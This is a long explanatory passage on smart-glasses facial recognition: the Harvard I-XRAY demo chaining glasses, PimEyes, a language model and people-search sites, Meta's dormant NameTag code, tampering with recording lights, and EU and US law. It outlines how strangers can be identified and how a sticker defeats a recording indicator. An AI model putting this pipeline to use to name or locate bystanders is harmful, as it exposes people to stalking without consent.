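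These figures are the students' own, and nobody seems to have checked them independently. The students didn't publish how many people they tested, how they chose them, or how often the system gave a wrong name. Malwarebytes' *Not Black Mirror* (2024) reports that the system gave wrong names in some cases, and Belanger notes that some of the claimed identifications have been contested.

It is also unclear what the students meant by "worked". As an invented example, suppose PimEyes finds a correct page for 60% of people, the language model picks the right name for 80% of those, and the people-search site has the right address for 70% of the people named correctly. The system would get the right name for 48% of people (0.6 × 0.8) and the right address for about 34% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). The success rate would therefore depend heavily on whether "worked" meant finding a correct page, the right name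 or the right address.

The people tested weren't a random sample of the public either. The students tried the system around Harvard's campus, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, and people there probably have more named photographs online than most. The rate of a third isn't really comparable to the similar rate in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, which used cooperative students and a gallery of their own college rather than people near a university and a search of the web.

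The reactions in the video are also weak evidence of accuracy. Ardayfio greeted a woman at the station by name and suggested they had met through a local foundation. She smiled and said "Oh, yeah" (Henkel and Kremer, 2024, *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*), though they had never met. People will politely agree with a stranger who seems to know them, so her answer doesn't confirm every detail he had found, but it does show how a few correct facts can win someone's trust.

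### What Meta and PimEyes replied

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the students' system "would work with any camera, phone or recording device". He added that Ray-Ban Meta glasses, unlike most such devices, have a light that shows people when the wearer is recording.

The first point is correct, and the students had made it themselves. But their system used Meta's glasses and sent the video through Instagram, which Meta also owns, so the company had more control over the early stages than it suggested in its reply.

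The light is a poor safeguard if people don't notice it or know what it means, and Hoda didn't notice it. Belanger reports that Ardayfio said he and Nguyen had covered the light to avoid attention, although the *New York Times* describes it as visible during the meeting with Hoda. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that by June 2026, modders were physically disabling the light to film covertly.

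PimEyes replied that it doesn't identify people and only links to pages with their photographs. This is accurate, but I-XRAY used a language model to find the person's name on those pages.

PimEyes's director, Giorgi Gobronidze, also objected to the project itself. Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* reports that PimEyes banned two accounts related to the students and was investigating six more. The students had broken its terms by uploading pictures of people without their consent. Gobronidze accused them of giving malicious people a "blueprint", but took some comfort that running such a system on a large scale would require an automatic connection to PimEyes, which the company doesn't allow.

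That limit may prevent a commercial product, but it didn't prevent I-XRAY, whose software uploaded pictures to PimEyes without any such agreement. A stalker needs even fewer searches than the students did. PimEyes could do more by detecting automated use. Biometric Update's *PimEyes responds to US senators’ claims of enabling ICE doxing* reports that Gobronidze said in November 2025 that the company suspends accounts for patterns of automation and for trying to get around the rule that users search only for themselves. He didn't give a figure for how much of this it catches.

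He also argued that the students could have used far more powerful tools, which he said were 20 to 35 percent more accurate than PimEyes. PimEyes may be replaceable, but many of the strongest systems, such as Clearview AI's, are not open to the public.

### Why the students kept the code private

The students wrote the software in four days and took a month to decide whether to post the video. They never released the code. Investors offered to fund further development, but Ardayfio said he and Nguyen did not want to turn the project into a business.

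They said they wanted to warn people. Before posting the video, they had found that almost nobody they talked to knew about PimEyes or how easily someone with a name can find a home address. Ardayfio reasoned that tens of millions of people now know about such technology, and that the number who would misuse it is several orders of magnitude smaller.

This argument is based on the number of people affected, not on how much harm each one suffers. One stalker can do enormous damage to one woman, while the warning makes a viewer safer only if she acts on it. Still, two students could write the code in four days, so it was not much of a secret, and somebody who already wanted to find a stranger could have done so with PimEyes alone. The video probably helped more people than it harmed, though nobody has measured either effect.

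The advice that came with it has three parts:

- Ask face-search engines such as PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID to remove your face from their results.
- Ask people-search sites to remove your address and other details.
- Freeze your credit and add a second login step to important accounts, in case your Social Security number has leaked.

Nguyen and Ardayfio removed the list of technologies from a later version of the document "for reasons of public security and privacy". They could not withdraw much, however, because the opt-out instructions have to name the services.

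The later version also says these removals make the technology "immediately" ineffective. Cox's case supports this for PimEyes, but a removal there may not last, as Cher Scarlett found. Some readers told the students that they couldn't remove themselves from one of the people-search sites. Nguyen and Ardayfio also conceded that new engines without an opt-out could appear.

To protect themselves, they removed information that would expose their home addresses but didn't try to make their faces unsearchable. For most people that is a sensible priority, because a stranger who learns their name does less damage if it doesn't lead to their home address.

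### Demonstrations since I-XRAY

In late 2025, the Dutch technology journalist Alexander Klöpping wore smart glasses in the Zuidas, Amsterdam's business district, and approached strangers for an item on the television programme *Eva*. Woodward (2025) reports in *AI glasses spark “RIP privacy” alarm in the Netherlands* that the glasses instantly found people's names and professions. Klöpping said he wanted to scare people by showing how simple the technology was.

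The method was not new. In *Are We Ready For This?*, the Free Press Journal noted that the software in the video resembled PimEyes. The newspaper could not verify whether the video was staged. The people in it appear to confirm their identities, but viewers can't tell how many others the system failed to identify.

The clip spread again in August 2026 with a caption claiming that a Dutch journalist had "just" tested the glasses. According to PRESS.LV's *Такие очки были только у супергероев* ("only superheroes had glasses like these"), the glasses supplied the picture, Klöpping's team started the search, and outside services and people handled the steps between the camera and the result. The glasses didn't display a profile. If this account is right, the Dutch version was less automatic than I-XRAY, although viewers could easily have thought it was more advanced.

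In 2024, Belanger suggested that glasses like I-XRAY might worry people less in the European Union because of its consent rules. If Klöpping's video is genuine, those rules did not stop a television team from using such glasses in Amsterdam.

At the RSA security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, demonstrated how he had used modified smart glasses to identify people in public in real time by matching their faces with public data, according to ID Tech Wire's *RSAC Talk Demonstrated Working Exploits Against Live Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). He had also attacked face recognition itself, opening a bank account with a computer-generated face and using live face-swapping software to avoid a watchlist match at a London railway station. Moore's talk is some evidence that a security professional could do what the students had done,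 but a demonstration of successful cases doesn't provide an error rate.

By September 2026, videos of people surprising strangers had become a genre of entertainment. Tech Times UK's *Meta AI Glasses Turn a Stranger's Face Into Viral Content* (2026) calls the genre "joybait" and describes a clip with 60 million views in which a creator wearing Meta glasses identifies and surprises a stranger. It is unclear how the creator knew who the stranger was. The glasses may only have filmed the encounter, and the name may have come from a face search, a mutual acquaintance or a prior arrangement. Anyone who watches such a clip can also take a still of the stranger's face and upload it to a face-search engine.

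## What the makers of smart glasses build and forbid

Meta, which makes the glasses the Harvard students used when they searched PimEyes's gallery of faces, once had a very large gallery too. In 2010, its social network, Facebook, began recognising faces in uploaded photographs and suggesting whom to tag. When Meta ended the feature in 2021, it said it would delete more than a billion face templates, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*. The company cited growing public concern and a lack of clear rules.

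### From photo tags to "Name Tag"

Meta had also tried to build face recognition into its first camera glasses in 2021, but gave up because of technical difficulties and ethical questions. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) describes a February 2026 *New York Times* report that Meta was planning to try again with a feature called "Name Tag", which it might release that year. The feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant.

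According to an internal memo, one reason for the timing was that Meta expected groups likely to attack the feature to have "their resources focused on other concerns". This suggests that the company expected strong objections and hoped to avoid them, though it doesn't prove that Meta had decided to launch.

More than 70 civil liberties groups asked Meta in April to drop the plan. Meta answered that it was still "thinking through" the question. On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the company had already put much of the system, now spelled "NameTag", into the glasses' phone app, which had more than 50 million downloads. Meta seems to have begun adding the code in January.

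Meta had not switched on facial recognition for its smart glasses, but the code for it was on consumers' phones. In SAN's *Meta adds facial recognition code for its smart glasses without telling anyone*, Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called the code evidence of exploration and said that "nothing has shipped to consumers", which is fair if it refers to a working feature. He also said that Meta was not building a central face database.

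A day after its first report, WIRED found that a new version of the app no longer contained the code libraries named for face recognition. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public pressure in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta denied the timing was related to WIRED's report. Biometric Update, however, wrote that the company did not say whether it had already planned the removal. The reason matters less than the fact that Meta can restore the code with an ordinary app update.

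### How the dormant system worked

The most detailed public account is *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (2026), by a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi. Buchodi examined one Android version of the app and found three small neural networks totaling about 100 megabytes.

One network detects faces in a picture. A second crops each face and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. The third and largest turns the aligned face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. All three follow designs that researchers have published, although Meta's embedding network seems to be a larger version of the published one.

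The app stored its gallery in a database on the phone, with one table for people and another for faces. Each face entry pointed to a person, and an index held the embeddings. The app compared each new embedding with the stored ones by cosine similarity. If one matched, it looked up the person's name and displayed a notification.

To test this, Buchodi called the app's recognition software directly and gave it a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the gallery was empty, the app sent no notification but saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called "NameTagsPending". Buchodi then put a single embedding in the gallery and ran the software again. The app sent the notification "Recognized Michel Foucault" and added nothing to the folder.

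The test shows that the parts worked together, but not how accurate they were, because the gallery held only one face and there was nobody else to mistake him for. Buchodi also notes that on an ordinary account the menus for the feature didn't appear, and the screen that the notification was supposed to open was missing. The database belonged to a system that Meta can fill remotely, but Buchodi never saw the company send it any identities. So there is no evidence here that Meta was secretly identifying people for its customers.

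The pending folder is the most worrying part for a stranger. Suppose the passenger on the train had worn the glasses with this system active. The woman opposite would have matched nobody in his gallery, but his phone would have kept a picture of her face and its embedding, even after a restart. If he learned her name a month later, the phone would already have what it needed to recognise her in that old picture. Buchodi suggests that the most literal reading of the folder's name is faces waiting for a name. Meta may have intended something milder, such as letting wearers label new friends, but the woman would not have agreed to that either.

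In September, Hamburg's data protection authority published an examination of an older model, the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. Its experts studied the app, recorded the data it sent and took the glasses apart. taz's *Filmen mit Smart Glasses in den meisten Fällen nicht erlaubt* reports that they found database tables apparently meant for face recognition, but the tables were empty and the authority assumed that no recognition was taking place yet. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* ("data protection authority warns of considerable risks") adds that the tables' names suggested this purpose and that tests didn't confirm it. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, describes the glasses as designed for face recognition, which is a stronger claim than empty tables can support. The tables could be preparation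 for a future feature or remains of the one Meta withdrew.

### Whose faces are in the gallery

The danger such a system would pose to a stranger depends mostly on whose faces are in its gallery. A company like Meta could plausibly use three kinds of gallery.

| Gallery | Whom the glasses could name | Who would stay unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer's contacts | Friends, colleagues, former partners and distant acquaintances | The woman on the train |
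| All users of a social network | Anyone whose account includes a picture of their face | People without an account, unless the gallery also covers friends' pictures of them |
| The open web | Anyone pictured on a page that the crawler has visited | People with no public pictures |

A gallery of contacts comes closest to what blind people and people with face blindness have asked for, because it lets them identify people they know in the room. It also produces far fewer false matches than a gallery of a billion faces. Suppose a wearer has one picture of each of 500 contacts, and the false match rate is one in a million. If the glasses check 1,000 strangers in a day, they will make 500,000 comparisons and produce a false match about once every two days. With a billion faces, the same rate would produce about 1,000 false matches for every stranger.

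Matching faces against a user's own contacts can still do harm. A man whose former partner has moved away to escape him could keep her photo in his contacts. He would recognise her himself if he noticed her, but the glasses could check every face in a crowded station and alert him when she walked past.

A gallery of all of a social network's users would let strangers identify many people. The woman on the train might have joined only to keep in touch with her cousins, but the passenger could learn her name without knowing any of them. A gallery drawn from the open web, like the one I-XRAY used, could identify her from her employer's staff page even if she had never joined a social network.

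Buchodi's analysis doesn't settle which of these Meta intended. SAN describes a system that would alert wearers to people they know. But storing the gallery on the phone limits how many people it can include more than which people. An embedding of 2,048 numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, so 500 contacts need about 4 megabytes and a billion people need about 8 terabytes, far more than a phone can hold. A company could still send each phone the embeddings of several thousand people the wearer is likely to meet, such as everyone at the wearer's university, many of whom would be strangers.

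Meta's other work on face recognition gives mixed evidence about its plans. The company licensed face recognition from ROC. Biometric Update reports that the licence was for internal development of smart glasses and allowed up to 10 million face templates. No ordinary wearer has 10 million contacts, but the limit doesn't show what Meta planned. A company might want that many templates simply to test how errors increase with the number of stored faces. Meta didn't activate ROC's technology for consumers, though remnants of it were also in the app.

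A Meta patent application published in August 2026 describes a narrower use. At a dinner party, the glasses recognise the wearer's wife, centre the camera on her, and leave out or blur the other guests. It also describes settings that would let people prevent others from searching for their identity. Meta first filed a version of the application in 2019, so it is weak evidence of what the company plans now.

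A proposed class action accuses Meta of using photographs from Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag without proper consent. Nobody has proved this.

### Google's ban on face recognition

Google has publicly forbidden the facial recognition that Meta explored. Its new glasses, developed with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, have been available for pre-order since November 2026 and are due to go on sale on 10 December. Buyers currently need a US or South Korean account. Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* describes separate protections for Google's assistant, Gemini, and for apps from other companies.

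When the wearer asks Gemini about something in view, software on the paired phone redacts the faces of bystanders before Gemini receives the image. Google says it deletes the image immediately after processing and doesn't use it for training or advertising. If the redaction works, it protects bystanders better than blurring on a company's server, because the unredacted image never reaches the server. No outsider has verified whether unredacted images remain for a time in the phone's memory or in diagnostic records.

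Redacting faces leaves race numbers and name badges legible. Google also doesn't automatically redact faces in the photos and videos a wearer saves, so a wearer could photograph someone with Google's glasses and later upload the picture to PimEyes, a face search engine.

Google's policies forbid apps from other companies from recognizing faces or identifying bystanders in real time. An app also needs the wearer's permission to use the camera on the glasses. Google's documentation leaves open whether the operating system would stop an app with camera permission from violating these policies.

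Suppose a wearer lets a menu-translation app use the camera. The phone passes the app a stream of images through a standard Android interface for image analysis. The app can look for text in each image, but it could also run a face detector and an embedding network on the same image and compare the result with a gallery of known faces. The permission covers access to the camera, and Google's documentation describes no general control over what the app then computes.

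Google could close this gap by redacting faces before any app receives an image, but the documentation doesn't show that it does. If it doesn't, the company has to find and remove offending apps, and it hasn't explained how it would do this for apps installed from outside its store. Biometric Update rightly adds that incomplete documentation doesn't prove that a forbidden app would run.

Google's earlier ban on facial recognition for Glass didn't stop FacialNetwork, and the technical obstacles are lower now. Buchodi found a complete recognition system that fits on an ordinary phone.

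One reasonable argument against redacting every image is that some apps need faces to work. An app that helps someone with memory loss recognise their grandchildren has to analyse faces, and a video call has to show them. Google's current ban already seems to exclude the memory aid. If Google later wanted to allow it, the company could redact images by default and give unredacted ones only to apps it had reviewed.

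### Whether Meta's glasses hide bystanders' faces

Meta makes a similar claim about redaction, and two Dutch organisations have tested it. The consumer association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, have taken Meta to court in Amsterdam over the glasses. At the hearing on 26 November 2026, Meta repeatedly denied that its glasses could recognise faces. Its lawyers said that the assistant doesn't describe people's facial features or answer requests to identify them. They also said that the glasses cover each face with a grey oval before sending an image to Meta's servers, according to The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt* ("Meta glasses recognise faces, despite what Meta tells the judge").

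Consumentenbond says the glasses don't cover faces. In *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (Kulche, 2026), the association's privacy expert reports that faces reached Meta's servers in sharp detail when a wearer asked the assistant a question, with no sign that the glasses had covered them. The association gave its technical investigation to the court as evidence. Kulche doesn't explain how the investigators examined the images, how many they checked, or which software version the glasses ran, so readers can't judge the test from his article alone.

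The Firewall's researchers put on the glasses, looked at photographs of well-known people and asked, in Dutch, "Hey Meta, who am I seeing now?" The assistant named Donald Trump, Tim Cook, Mark Rutte and Mark Zuckerberg, among others. The researchers then themselves covered faces in photographs with a grey oval and shared those pictures with Meta AI, which could no longer identify the people in them.

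This comparison is useful because models can name famous people from parts of a picture other than the face, as Bao and colleagues found. If the assistant had been relying on the scene, the ovals should have made less difference. But the test was small and was run by a party to the lawsuit. The researchers also sent the edited pictures to Meta AI instead of looking at them through the glasses, so the two conditions differed in more than the oval. The assistant also described a man's moustache and judged from someone's mouth that they were happy, which is also hard to reconcile with what Meta's lawyers told the court.

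Both tests suggest that faces reach the model. They don't show that the glasses can name private people, since everyone listed was famous. The Firewall found that Meta's assistant failed to refuse requests to identify people. OpenAI measured similar failures in its own models, but Meta had told a judge that its assistant doesn't answer such requests.

Meta disputes that it processes data unlawfully, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*. That answers the lawsuit's main accusation, but not the specific finding that images arrive with faces unredacted. The redaction might have failed in some software versions, or Meta might remove faces only after the images arrive, which would be a different protection from the one it described. The court expects to rule by 24 December.

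It matters to bystanders where the removal happens, because people may look at images that reach a company. Lebanon24's *70 شخصاً يقاضون ميتا بسبب نظاراتها الذكية* ("70 people sue Meta over its smart glasses") reports that more than 70 people are suing Meta after contractors in Kenya reviewed sensitive footage from the glasses, including scenes of people undressing. Meta intends to defend itself, and says that the reviews help improve its products and that it takes steps to remove identifying information.

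### What a recording light tells a bystander

The only safeguard that people in view of the glasses can see is the small recording light on the front. Redaction also protects them, but they cannot see it happen.

Meta promises a bright white light that people can't miss, and says the camera switches off if somebody covers the light. Consumentenbond tested both claims for *Camerabril kan stiekem filmen, ondanks 'privacy-updates'* ("camera glasses can film secretly despite 'privacy updates'"). In full sun, testers sometimes couldn't see the light, especially from a distance. An ordinary sticker did stop the camera, but a special sticker costing a few euros lets just enough light out at the sides to fool the sensor. With that sticker on, the glasses could still film on 2 September, after all of Meta's updates.

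The problem extends beyond Meta. The Dutch data protection authority examined six models and found that nearly all had lights that were hard to see or easy to cover, and that most kept recording with the light covered. Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice* notes that the authority didn't name the manufacturers because it had tested a sample and didn't want to rank products.

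Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reached a more favourable conclusion after checking glasses from several distances and in different light. It told the newspaper taz that the signal was clearly recognisable from a few metres away (*Heimlich filmen leicht gemacht*, "secret filming made easy"). The industry association Bitkom goes further and argues that glasses with a clear light are easier to identify as a camera in use than an active smartphone, according to Presse Augsburg's *Vzbv klagt gegen Meta und Ray-Ban wegen Kamerabrillen*. Bitkom has a point, since bystanders can't see a phone's screen, but they do know that someone pointing a phone at them may be filming.

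People who see the recording light may also not know what it means. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid isn't a neutral source, because it has filed a criminal complaint over the sale of these glasses, but its result is compatible with the regulator's. More people may learn the signal as the glasses become common.

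Even someone who knows what the light means can wrongly assume that the camera isn't taking a picture when the light is off. Meta's light comes on when the wearer saves a photograph or video, but stays off when the camera takes a picture for a question to the assistant. Meta's reason is that the wearer's gallery doesn't keep that picture. Google has made the same choice for Gemini.

| What the wearer does | Meta's light | What an attentive bystander can learn |
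|---|---|---|
| Films or takes a photograph | Flashes | The camera is recording |
| Films with a special sticker over the light | Flashes behind the sticker | Probably nothing |
| Asks the assistant who or what is in view | Stays off | Nothing |
| Later uploads the photograph to a face-search engine | Stays off | Nothing |

Meta's distinction makes sense for a wearer who wants to know what is in their gallery, but it is backwards for the woman on the train. A holiday video in which she walks past may never lead anyone to her name, while asking the assistant who she is could identify her at once if the assistant answered. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, recommends that the signal also cover pictures taken for an AI assistant and stay on long enough for people to notice.

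A light designed according to this advice would still not show what happens to the picture. It would flash the same way whether the wearer was translating a menu, filming family or taking a photograph to upload to PimEyes. A bystander who notices the light can object or turn away, but by then the camera may already have a clear picture of her face.

Some manufacturers are considering audible signals, lights that are harder to tamper with, and glasses without a camera, according to Biometric Update. A sound would be more intrusive for the wearer than a light and easy to miss on a noisy train, but it would reach blind bystanders, who get no warning from a light.

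## What the law says about naming strangers by face

A recording light may warn a woman on a train that someone is filming her, but it can't stop that person from using her face to find her name. Whether the law forbids this depends on who does it and where. The European Union has a general rule on identifying people by their faces. The United States leaves the matter largely to the states, so people in Chicago have rights that people in most other American cities lack.

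Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". *What is special category data?*, a guide by Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, defines biometric data as data that results from "specific technical processing" and allows or confirms unique identification. An ordinary photograph, such as the passenger's snapshot, doesn't meet this definition and is ordinary personal data, but the face embedding that a search engine computes from it falls under the ban.

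*GDPR Article 9*, as published by Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists ten exceptions. Most of them, such as medical care and legal claims, have little to do with identifying a stranger on a train. Explicit consent would be enough, but nobody has asked the woman for it. The exception for "manifestly public data" covers only what the person herself made public, and the woman's employer posted her staff portrait. The European Data Protection Board has also taken the view, in guidance on police face recognition, that publishing a photograph doesn't publish the biometric data that software can extract from it. A company's "legitimate interest", which justifies a lot of ordinary data processing, isn't among the exceptions.

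Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to notify a person in writing before it scans her face geometry, state why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get her written release. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that she can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. She can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are higher. In 2023 the court counted every scan as a separate violation, so a company that negligently scanned one face 100 times risked paying $100,000. The legislature changed the act in 2024, and the same company would now owe her $1,000. Facebook settled a class action under the act over its photo tags for $650 million.

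Texas also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that it had captured biometric data without the required consent, according to Biometric Update. A settlement that large can change a company's plans, though the money went to the state, not to the people in the photographs. The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind.

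### The company that trains the assistant

A developer that collects captioned photographs from the web processes the personal data of everyone in them. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* describes draft guidelines on this practice, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026. If the collection includes data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR, the developer needs one of that article's exceptions as well as one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds. The EDPB suggests that an earlier European court ruling may help a company that picks up such data only incidentally and takes measures against collecting and spreading it, but stresses that there is no general exemption.

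It is less clear whether Article 9 covers a captioned staff portrait that a developer uses to train a general model. The article concerns data processed to identify someone, and a company whose assistant refuses to name people has a decent argument that it has no such purpose. That argument would be much weaker if the assistant did name them. Refusals may therefore help OpenAI legally even if some users get around them, which fits the legal concerns behind its original policy.

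Texas law makes a similar distinction explicitly. Since January 2026, its consent rule has exempted training AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive consumers. In 2021 it made the company behind Ever, a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, because the company had misled them about the app's face-recognition feature. This power is less useful to a stranger whom an assistant names from a photo, since the assistant's developer has probably never promised that person anything.

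The EU's AI Act doesn't fit assistants very well. It defines biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database. An assistant that names a face from its training alone has no such database, so the act's rules on identification may not cover it. They probably would cover the same assistant if it were connected to a face-search engine. The act also bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation, with or without a database. It could therefore restrict an assistant more for guessing a stranger's sexual orientation from her face than for naming her, even though her name is more useful to a stalker.

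### The face-search engine

The AI Act is much clearer about companies such as PimEyes and Clearview AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or from camera footage. Scraping is untargeted when a crawler collects whatever faces it finds instead of looking for a particular person. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

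An engine could stop crawling and argue that searching its old gallery neither creates nor expands a database. It would still have a problem under Article 9 of the GDPR, because the gallery contains embeddings of people who never consented. European regulators applied this reasoning to Clearview before the AI Act existed.

| Decision or settlement | What it imposed on Clearview | What followed |
|---|---|---|
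| Italy, Greece and France (2022) | Fines of €20 million each, and orders to stop and delete data | France added €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands (2024) | A fine of €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if it didn't stop | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |
| Settlement in an Illinois court (2022) | No access for most private companies and individuals anywhere in the US | Clearview sells to government agencies |
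| Settlement of US class actions (2025) | A payment tied to 23% of the company's value | No new limits on the service |

The European fines changed little, and the gallery of faces Clearview claims to hold has kept growing. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR didn't apply to it. That reading is doubtful, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Britain kept the same rule after leaving the EU. A tribunal there threw out a fine of about £7.5 million in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. Even when regulators win, however, they can't collect a fine by seizing assets if the company has none in Europe.

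The 2022 Illinois settlement did more to protect the woman on the train, because it keeps the passenger from buying access to Clearview. Clearview had already announced in 2020 that it would drop its private customers, so the settlement partly made an existing promise binding. The 2025 settlement is more unusual because it gives people whose faces are in the gallery a stake in the company, estimated to be worth about $52 million. They will therefore get more if Clearview's business does well.

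PimEyes has faced less pressure. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings for a fine in December 2022, but that step alone didn't oblige the company to change anything. People in Germany can still subscribe. PimEyes restricted users to searching for themselves and later blocked searches for children, but these changes seem to have followed public criticism more than any order from a regulator.

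### The maker of the glasses

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which may cover a person wearing smart glasses but doesn't cover the manufacturer. ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* reproduces a passage from the regulation's preamble that says the law still applies to companies that "provide the means" for such activities. The EDPB took the same position in a statement on smart glasses of 13 October 2026, reprinted by Europrivacy (2026). It wrote that makers and app providers can't transfer their obligations to users when they act as controllers, meaning that they decide why and how to process personal data.

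According to a lawyer for The Firewall whom Soares quotes, Meta argued at the Amsterdam hearing in November that the wearer is responsible in most cases. This is hard to reconcile with an example in A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), where a company that analyses camera images to answer a wearer's question may itself be a controller. The board also considers consent invalid if the company obtains it after the recording.

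Face recognition that runs entirely on the wearer's phone is a harder case. Meta's dormant NameTag system stored its gallery there, so Meta could argue that it never received the embeddings and that the wearer alone controls them. But Meta would have decided that the phone keeps the faces of strangers it doesn't recognise, which looks like deciding how and why to process them. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the Hamburg regulator concluded that both Meta and the wearer would have to satisfy Article 9 if face recognition were switched on. A court could disagree with the regulator.

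The AI Act doesn't ban such glasses for consumers. Its ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places covers only law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security has proposed spending $7.5 million on glasses that immigration officers could use to identify people in real time, according to Biometric Update.

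Consumer glasses that compare strangers' faces with a gallery would more likely count as a high-risk system. Their maker would then have to manage risks, keep records and test accuracy, among other duties. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reported the new date when negotiators agreed on the delay. A maker that launched face recognition in early 2027 would have to comply with the GDPR but not yet with these duties.

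In Illinois, a glasses maker that collected face scans would need a written release from everyone the glasses scanned, which is hardly possible on a busy street. The maker might try to rely on a 2024 decision about Facebook's photo tags. A man without a Facebook account had sued because the software computed numbers from his face in friends' photographs. A federal appeals court ruled against him on this point because the numbers couldn't identify him. But those numbers existed for only a fraction of a second. A system that keeps such numbers for a stranger until the wearer learns her name would be much harder to defend this way.

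### The wearer

If the passenger's search counts as a "purely personal or household activity", the GDPR doesn't apply to him. The EU's Court of Justice has read this household exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a man who had filmed police officers in a Latvian station and put the video on YouTube (*Buivids*, 2019). Both had published what they collected, though, and the passenger might not share what he finds with anyone.

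*Ryneš* (2014) is closer to his case because the homeowner hadn't published anything. The homeowner had fixed a camera to his house to protect his family, and it also filmed the public street. The court held that this went beyond a purely personal activity.

The Hamburg regulator relies on these judgments. It compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers' faces to someone operating a body-worn camera, and holds both the wearer and Meta responsible. The law firm Noerr disagrees, arguing in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that *Ryneš* was about a fixed camera that filmed everyone continuously, and that the exemption should depend on why someone records, not only where.

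Noerr's reading makes more sense for holiday pictures, which people have always taken with strangers in the background, but it doesn't obviously help the passenger. Noerr treats targeted recordings of individuals as socially unacceptable, whatever the device, and the passenger has photographed one particular woman to find out her name. He could well lose on either reading. But the EDPB's examples don't settle his case, because the board considers sharing a picture with family or friends exempt and posting it publicly not exempt, and he has done neither.

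The exemption matters even more for recognising faces than for filming them. A wearer who films outside the exemption can still claim a legitimate interest, and the Hamburg regulator thinks a blind wearer might sometimes succeed. But Article 9 requires more than a legitimate interest for recognising faces. Outside the exemption, a blind woman whose glasses name her colleagues would therefore generally need their explicit consent. They could agree when she adds them to the gallery, but the glasses would also have to scan everyone else in the room to find them.

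The AI Act hardly applies to private wearers, because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under it. For example, the high-risk rules generally require at least two people to check a match before an organisation acts on it, but the passenger could act on his own guess. Other laws can still apply to him, including criminal laws on stalking or secret recording, even when the GDPR doesn't.

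American law is even looser in most places. Illinois's act counts "any individual" as a private entity, so a wearer there who scanned strangers himself might need their written permission. If he uploaded a photograph to PimEyes instead, he could argue that PimEyes did the scanning. The Texas law covers only commercial purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a man who was just curious. In most other states, a stalking or harassment law would probably apply only after he had used a stranger's name to bother the stranger.

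### What governments did in late 2026

Several authorities turned their attention to smart glasses within a few weeks of one another, but none of the steps in this table created a new legal duty.

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB statement on smart glasses | 13 October | Guidance on existing law |
| Letter from two US senators to Meta | 29 October | Questions to a company |
| Report by an Irish parliamentary committee | 10 November | Recommendation to ban glasses that can record covertly |
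| Paper by five EU governments | 27 November | Proposal for a common approach |
| Warning by a European Commissioner | 1 December | Statement about existing law |

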